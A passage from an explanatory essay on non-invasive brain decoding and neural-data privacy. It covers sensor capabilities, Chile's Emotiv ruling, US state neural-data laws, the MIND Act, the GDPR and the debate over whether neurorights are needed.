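A consumer device removes the need to get someone into a hospital, but it measures far less. The table compares the main non-invasive sensors. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. MEG and scalp EEG are both much faster than fMRI but much worse at locating activity.

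| Sensor | Where people can use it | What researchers had decoded by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7-tesla fMRI | A small number of research centres | Viewed photographs in some detail; imagined pictures that people had memorised, with averaging |
| 3-tesla fMRI | Many hospitals and universities | Viewed photographs, roughly, within 15 seconds; the gist of heard and imagined stories |
| MEG | Specialised laboratories | Individual words that people read or hear; viewed pictures, with averaging |
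| Laboratory EEG | Most laboratories and clinics | Individual words, less well than MEG; viewed pictures, with averaging |
| Consumer EEG headset | Home or work | Estimates of states such as attention, rather than thoughts |

These results differ from mind reading in large part because they depend on averaging recordings of repeated viewings. Iyer and colleagues note that MEG and EEG studies of pictures have relied on 12 to 80 viewings of the same image. Averaging *n* recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*, so an average over 80 viewings has about a ninth of the noise of a single one. A passing thought usually occurs only once, so there are usually no repeated recordings to average.

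*Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies on words. The researchers, several of whom work at Facebook's owner, Meta, used EEG and MEG recordings of 723 people reading or listening to a total of five million words in three languages. Their system could decode some words that were absent from its training data. It did better with MEG than EEG, and with reading than listening. Accuracy kept rising with the amount of training data, so companies that collect many recordings should be able to improve on these results. But these were words that people saw or heard, and the researchers still describe non-invasive decoding of language as an open challenge.

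Whole sentences are harder to decode. *Beyond Parallel Tracking* (2026) calls decoding continuous text from EEG "extremely challenging". *Brain-CLIPLM* assumes that EEG is too noisy to specify a full sentence, so it recovers a few cues to the meaning and has a language model build a sentence around them. That may be a sensible way to help a patient communicate, but much of the sentence would come from the language model rather than the brain. Imagined pictures are harder still. Zhang and colleagues found one attempt to generate them from EEG, and a classifier recognised the results only slightly more often than the 2.5 percent expected by chance.

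The most likely way to use the Texas decoder outside a hospital may be with a cap for functional near-infrared spectroscopy. Huth told UT Austin that his team's approach should transfer to this method, at lower resolution, because it tracks blood flow, as fMRI does. This is more plausible because a cap might not need to cover the entire head. NIH reported the team's finding that signals from a single region, either in the prefrontal cortex or where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet, could reproduce most of the word sequences that the decoder obtained from the whole brain. Huth's claim is still only a prediction, and a cap-based decoder would need calibration data from its wearer.

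Current headsets are a threat mainly in Ienca's broad sense, and the need for calibration offers much less protection against that threat. A company can train a model on thousands of other people and apply it to a new customer without learning how that customer's brain represents particular objects. The Israeli start-up Hemispheric is developing a medical product that uses a similar approach. According to Ynetnews' *The Israeli startup that cracked the brain’s code with AI*, the company trained a model on more than 250,000 hours of EEG and behavioural data from over 100,000 people. A patient wears a headset for about 15 minutes while doing tasks on a tablet or phone, and the model produces measurements meant to help doctors diagnose conditions such as depression, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease.

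Hemispheric wants regulators to approve this as a medical test, and its patients would know they were taking one. The company has not published accuracy figures in that report, so the model may work less well than its size suggests. But if 15 minutes of EEG can help to diagnose depression, a similar recording from a concentration or meditation headset might also reveal depression to a company that the wearer had only allowed to measure their concentration. Silently naming animals would not obviously prevent this.

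## What the law protects and whether a new right is needed

In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from a former senator's use of a headset of this kind. The former senator, Guido Girardi, had used the Insight, an EEG headset that Emotiv sells to the public. The headset sends recordings to Emotiv's cloud, and the company could use them for research unless the customer opted out, according to BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023). Girardi said he had never given permission for that use. Emotiv told the court that its users sign consent forms and that it anonymises the data before any research.

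Girardi was one of the senators who had proposed the 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution on which the case partly rested. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the amendment requires the law to give special protection to "brain activity" and "the information derived from it". The second phrase seems broad enough to include a decoded picture or a depression score, but the court's order dealt mainly with stored recordings, so nobody knows how far the phrase extends.

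The court also told Chile's public health institute and customs authority to make sure the headset's sale and use complied with the law. In 2024 the institute concluded that the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, and that it therefore fell outside the institute's ordinary powers. This left the headset without an obvious regulator, although the constitution covered it. A bill with detailed rules has passed the Senate, and in April 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still hearing from experts on it. Until it becomes law, a Chilean who objects to what a company does with a brain recording has to go to court, as Girardi did.

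### Six American states

Colorado passed the first American neural-data law in 2024, followed by California a few months later, Montana and Connecticut in 2025, and Vermont in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware became the sixth state on 2 September 2026. Vermont adopted a list of rights. The other five added neural data to existing privacy laws, so protection in those states depends heavily on what each older law was for.

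| State | In force | What counts as neural data | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of activity in the brain, spinal cord or other nerves that a device can process | Businesses under the state privacy act |
| California | January 2025 | Measurements of the same activity, but nothing inferred from "nonneural information" | Businesses under the state consumer privacy act |
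| Montana | October 2025 | Similar measurements, but not "downstream physical effects" such as breathing rate | Organisations that handle genetic data; government agencies |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord only | Businesses that handle residents' sensitive data, with many exemptions |
| Vermont | May 2026 | Not yet defined | Not specified |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Neural data, with inferences that reveal sensitive categories also protected | Businesses with data on 10,000 residents, or fewer if they earn enough from selling it; third parties that acquire personal data from them |

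Colorado's law might protect almost all neural data or hardly any, depending on how a court reads one definition. Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Protecting the Privacy of Individuals' Biological Data* (2024) protects neural data as a kind of "biological data", which it defines as data that someone uses, or intends to use, "for identification purposes". Companies rarely use brain recordings this way, so Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, doubts that the law covers many consumer recordings. However, the definition ends by stating that biological data includes neural data, and the act's opening declaration lists neural data separately, without the condition about identification. The declaration suggests that legislators meant to protect all neural data, though a company's lawyers could reasonably argue otherwise.

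California's definition is broader, but the state gives customers less control over their data. Colorado requires a business to obtain consent before it collects or uses neural data. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) explains that Californians have only a limited right to opt out, which doesn't apply when the company needs the data to provide what the customer asked for. Victory adds that California's stricter rules apply only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about someone. California's law does cover employees, unlike Colorado's, so a lorry driver whose employer monitors drowsiness with a headset would have rights over the recordings only in California.

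The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2025) has some of the strictest rules on paper. A company needs separate consent to use brain data beyond its primary purpose or to pass the data to a third party, which it must name. It also needs consent to sell the data or give them to an insurer or employer. But these duties apply to an "entity", which the act still defines as an organisation that sells genetic tests or handles genetic data. A headset company that does neither would seem to be exempt. Victory suspects that legislators kept the old definition by accident.

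Connecticut's law is the most useful of the four older ones for an ordinary headset customer. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) requires a business to get the customer's consent to handle sensitive data, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. If Emotiv's consent forms were the usual kind, its defence in Chile would probably have failed under this rule alone. Customers can also ask to see inferences the company has drawn about them.

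Consent matters because of what companies allow themselves to do with users' brain data. Crawford reported a 2024 Neurorights Foundation survey of 30 companies, which found that 29 had unrestricted access to this data. A company whose software analyses recordings on its own servers needs access to them, so that finding is less alarming than it looks. The survey also found that 20 companies could share the data and two were selling it. This is better evidence of a problem, though permission to share data doesn't prove that a company has shared it.

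### Research, hospitals and police

Connecticut's neural-data law exempts universities, non-profit organisations, state agencies, and hospitals and insurers covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. It also exempts information collected under the federal rules for research on human subjects. The exemptions are sensible in that those institutions already answer to ethics boards or medical confidentiality rules. But they mean that the kind of recording used to train Brain-IT is usually outside the neural-data law when it is first collected.

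Montana exempts medical information only if the patient has given separate informed consent to the use of their brain data. Its exemption for research mentions genetic data and biological samples but not brain recordings, probably another result of adapting a law about DNA. A volunteer in a clinical trial can also lose the right to see their brain data or have it destroyed, if the consent form warned them of this.

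Most consumer privacy laws have little to do with police, but Montana's act restricts them. A government agency there may collect or use brain data only under a specific state law, a search warrant or an investigative subpoena. To search a company's database of brain recordings, it needs a court to find probable cause, unless the customer has waived their rights. This would stop a police officer from getting a suspect's file just by asking a headset company, but a judge could still authorise a forced scan.

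Most of these laws also leave enforcement to a state's attorney general. Several bills of 2026 would have let individuals sue, including an early version of Vermont's, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The version that Vermont's governor signed on 18 May, *An act relating to neurological rights* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), does not, and it contains no penalties or duties for companies. It recognises six rights, among them "mental and neural data privacy", and gives an advisory council until January 2027 to propose definitions.

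None of these laws could have been a response to the "mind-reading" headlines of autumn 2026. The first four states passed theirs before Beliy and colleagues posted the Brain-IT preprint on 29 October 2025. Vermont's act does not mention decoders, and Delaware's governor signed the bill there two weeks before Jeffay reported on the Weizmann Institute's publicity. Legislators were thinking about headsets and, in Colorado, about data that somebody might decode "currently or in the future".

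### Congress and UNESCO

The main federal proposal in the United States, U.S. Congress' *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), or MIND Act, would order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study what a federal standard for brain data should contain, and would authorise $10 million for the work. It would impose no duties on private companies. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the bill in September 2025, after writing to the FTC about brain data and receiving no answer. Their announcement, Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data*, describes the bill as establishing a federal standard, which is more than the text would do.

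S. 2925 would eventually restrict how federal agencies use neurotechnology. The FTC would have a year to report, the White House science office another 180 days to write guidance and the budget office 60 days to make it binding. A ban on uses that break the guidance would start a year after that. If everyone met their deadlines, the ban would take effect about two years and eight months after the bill became law. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview*.

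The MIND Act's definitions are better than its timetable. The bill covers neural data from the brain and other nerves, as well as "other related data", such as eye movements, voice and heart rate, when someone could use them to infer a mental state. The FTC would have to consider uses in policing, employment, insurance and schools, and whether to forbid some of them even when the person consents.

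A general federal privacy law could help or do harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, warned in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) that one proposal, the SECURE Data Act, would prevent states from passing stronger rules as technology changes. But Quinlan reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026) that experts thought Congress was highly unlikely to pass any such law that year.

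UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, dated 12 November 2025, addresses governments, research organisations and companies, but it isn't legally binding, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. A brochure for UNESCO describes the Recommendation's subject as neural data and "data that can infer mental states". The Recommendation and the MIND Act therefore both cover more than brain recordings, but neither gives anyone a right they could enforce today.

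### Europe's general rules

The European Union relies on its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The regulation doesn't mention brain data, but it covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to an identifiable brain recording just as it does to an address or a photograph. Companies, universities and hospitals have to comply. Police work comes under a separate EU directive.

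The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data about health, data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, and biometric data used to identify someone. Brain data are not a listed category, but a decoder might extract information from them that belongs to one. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information can count as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A depression score or a decoded thought about how to vote would therefore get the extra protection.

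The GDPR gives research more freedom. Scientists may often reuse data collected for another purpose if they take precautions such as removing names, and privately funded work can count as research. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues (2024), who analyse the Emotiv ruling, conclude that neither Chile's old data law nor the GDPR seems adequate to protect brain data. That conclusion is probably too harsh on the GDPR for health data, but it is fairer for decoded content that fits none of the special categories, such as a remembered face.

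### A volunteer's scans, decoded by a company

Suppose a volunteer spends 40 sessions in a university's scanner looking at photographs. She signs a form that lets the university share her fMRI scans, without her name, for research. Five years later a company downloads them. It reconstructs the photographs, estimates her risk of depression, and tries to decode whatever was on her mind between pictures. (The last attempt would probably produce nothing intelligible with present methods, but the law should not depend on that.)

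If the university's licence allowed only research and education, as the licence for the Minnesota recordings does, the company may have broken it, which would give the university grounds for complaint. The volunteer didn't sign the licence, so she would probably have to rely on some other law.

A privacy law helps her only if her scans count as neural data, and it is unclear whether fMRI scans do, because fMRI measures blood oxygen. Montana's law excludes information about "the downstream physical effects of neural activity". The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) gives the example of a person who wears an EEG headset during a memory test. The law covers the electrical signals but not the person's sweating. A change in blood flow is also a physical effect of neural activity, so a company could argue that fMRI scans are excluded too. A court would probably reject this argument, since the act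 also covers data "associated with neural activity" and it would be absurd to exclude the main tool of human brain research. Connecticut's simpler definition covers any information from measuring the activity of the central nervous system, which leaves much less room for the argument.

The missing name is a bigger obstacle. Connecticut protects data that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person, and the GDPR uses a similar test. If the company doesn't know who the volunteer is and has no realistic way to find out, she may have no claim under either law, however much it decodes. Colorado's legislators declared that neural data always contain information that may link the data to a person, because every brain is unique. In practice, someone would usually need another recording of the same brain, labelled with her name, to identify her. A match is unlikely if she has been scanned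 only once, and more likely if she later buys a headset or becomes a patient, provided the two kinds of recording can be compared.

If the company does identify her, the answer depends on where she lives.

In Connecticut, the university's exemption would not automatically pass to the company. A business that handles sensitive data must comply even if the data concern only a few people, so the company would need her consent, and a form that allowed research would be unlikely to cover a commercial depression score. The company could best reply that its own work is research conducted under the federal rules, which the act exempts. The reconstructed pictures may not be protected, because the act covers genetic and biometric data "or information derived therefrom" but has no such phrase after neural data. A court might still decide that a picture decoded from a scan is itself neural data, because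 it is information generated by measuring the brain.

In Colorado, the company would need consent if a court read the definition broadly. If the court applied the condition about identification, the company might not need consent for decoding, although matching the scans to her name could itself count as identification. In California, she could at most opt out, and only if the company was large enough for the consumer privacy act to apply. Her risk of depression is plainly a characteristic that the company has inferred, but the fact that she once looked at two giraffes is not, and a stray thought about dinner might not be either. California's stricter rules could therefore cover the medical prediction but not the decoding of what she saw or thought, which most people would call mind reading.

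Montana's consent rules would help her only if the company also handled genetic data. Delaware's amended law, from January 2027, fits her situation better than most. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, the law extends to third parties that acquire personal data from a business it covers, and it treats inferences that reveal sensitive facts as sensitive data. It also requires businesses to investigate who receives the data they disclose. These provisions would apply to her only if the law covered the university that shared the scans.

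A European volunteer could object to the depression score, and the company would need her explicit consent or another justification such as research. A Chilean volunteer could, like Girardi, ask a court to order the company to delete both the scans and the "information derived from" them. Her case would be harder than his, because she agreed to let researchers share her scans, while he was fighting a company's standard terms. None of these laws clearly requires the company to delete what its decoder has already learned from her scans.

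### Whether mental privacy needs its own right

Supporters of new rights, such as Yuste and Ienca and Andorno, think existing law was designed for information that people have already revealed. The volunteer's case partly supports their view. In Europe and California, her health information gets stronger protection than her thoughts because legislators have created a category for illness but not for thoughts. But that gap is narrow, and adding a sentence to an ordinary statute could close it. Most of her other difficulties (the missing name, the research exemption, the lack of a regulator) would be much the same if the university had shared her DNA instead.

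The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argues in *Novel Neurorights* (2022) that states should reject the proposed rights. He accepts that neurotechnology raises human-rights concerns, but thinks the proposals add to a list of rights that is already too long, treat the brain as more special than it is, and neglect the scholarship on when a new human right is justified. He would develop existing rights instead. The obvious one is freedom of thought, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protected long before anyone could decode a brain scan. The UN Human Rights Committee stated in 1993 that no one can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. That principle forbids a forced mind-reading scan more directly than any of the American statutes do.

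Spichak, a journalist who has reported on the dispute, notes that some experts believe the neurorights movement undermines existing protections. If one country adopts a separate right to mental privacy, a government lawyer elsewhere could argue that freedom of thought must never have included it.

Supporters can reply that a general right does little for anyone until a court applies it, and that courts have seldom had to apply freedom of thought to anything like a brain scan. Human-rights treaties also mainly bind states, while most brain recordings outside laboratories and hospitals belong to companies. Girardi won a claim against a company. Critics answer that ordinary privacy and data-protection law could have supported much of the same result. Stanford Law School's discussion treats this objection as serious but argues that the amendment gives information derived from the brain a constitutional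 status it would otherwise lack. The ruling can't settle this disagreement because the judges found violations of both mental integrity and privacy and never had to choose between them.

Critics have a stronger case when they complain that neurorights are badly defined. One of the six rights in Vermont's act is to "change an individual's decision regarding neurotechnology". Read literally, this allows anyone to change another person's decision. The drafters presumably meant that people may change their own decisions, but a right worded this unclearly will not be much use against a company with good lawyers. Supporters can fairly say that most rights began as vague phrases that legislation made precise, but Chile adopted its phrase in October 2021, and five years later its deputies had still not finished the bill to define it.

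In *Brain Data in Context* (2024), Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera object instead to the focus on the brain. They argue that the privacy problems of neurotechnology are, at least for now, no different from those of genetic testing and online surveillance. They prefer Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", on which a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The theory fits the volunteer's case well, because she gave her scans to scientists under the norms of research and the company moved them into a market with different norms. Doing this with a blood sample would have wronged her in the same way. Susser and Cabrera also worry that focusing too much on what is distinctive about the brain will weaken the effort to pass better privacy law for everyone.

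Victory makes a similar point about emotions. A company might infer that someone is afraid from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech, and learn at least as much as it would from a brain recording. It is hard to see why the person should care which measurements the company used, but California and Montana would not treat the inference as neural data.

The usual argument for treating brain data differently is that people choose what they type or say but not what their neurons do. That distinguishes brain data from search histories but not from heartbeats, which are also involuntary. If involuntary disclosure is what matters, the law should cover every sensor that causes it, not only those that record the brain. This is roughly the purpose of the MIND Act's "other related data" and Delaware's rule on inferences. Supporters of mental privacy could accept both provisions without giving up anything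 they care about, and UNESCO's member states have already covered neural and non-neural data in one document.

Such rules about inferences would not replace some control over the recordings themselves, because they apply only once somebody draws an inference, which may be years after the recording. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asked The Colorado Sun (2025) what anyone could read from today's data "five years from now". Critics can say the same of a stored DNA sample or ten years of location data. That is a good argument for limiting how long companies keep all three, but not for delaying limits on brain recordings until there is a general law.
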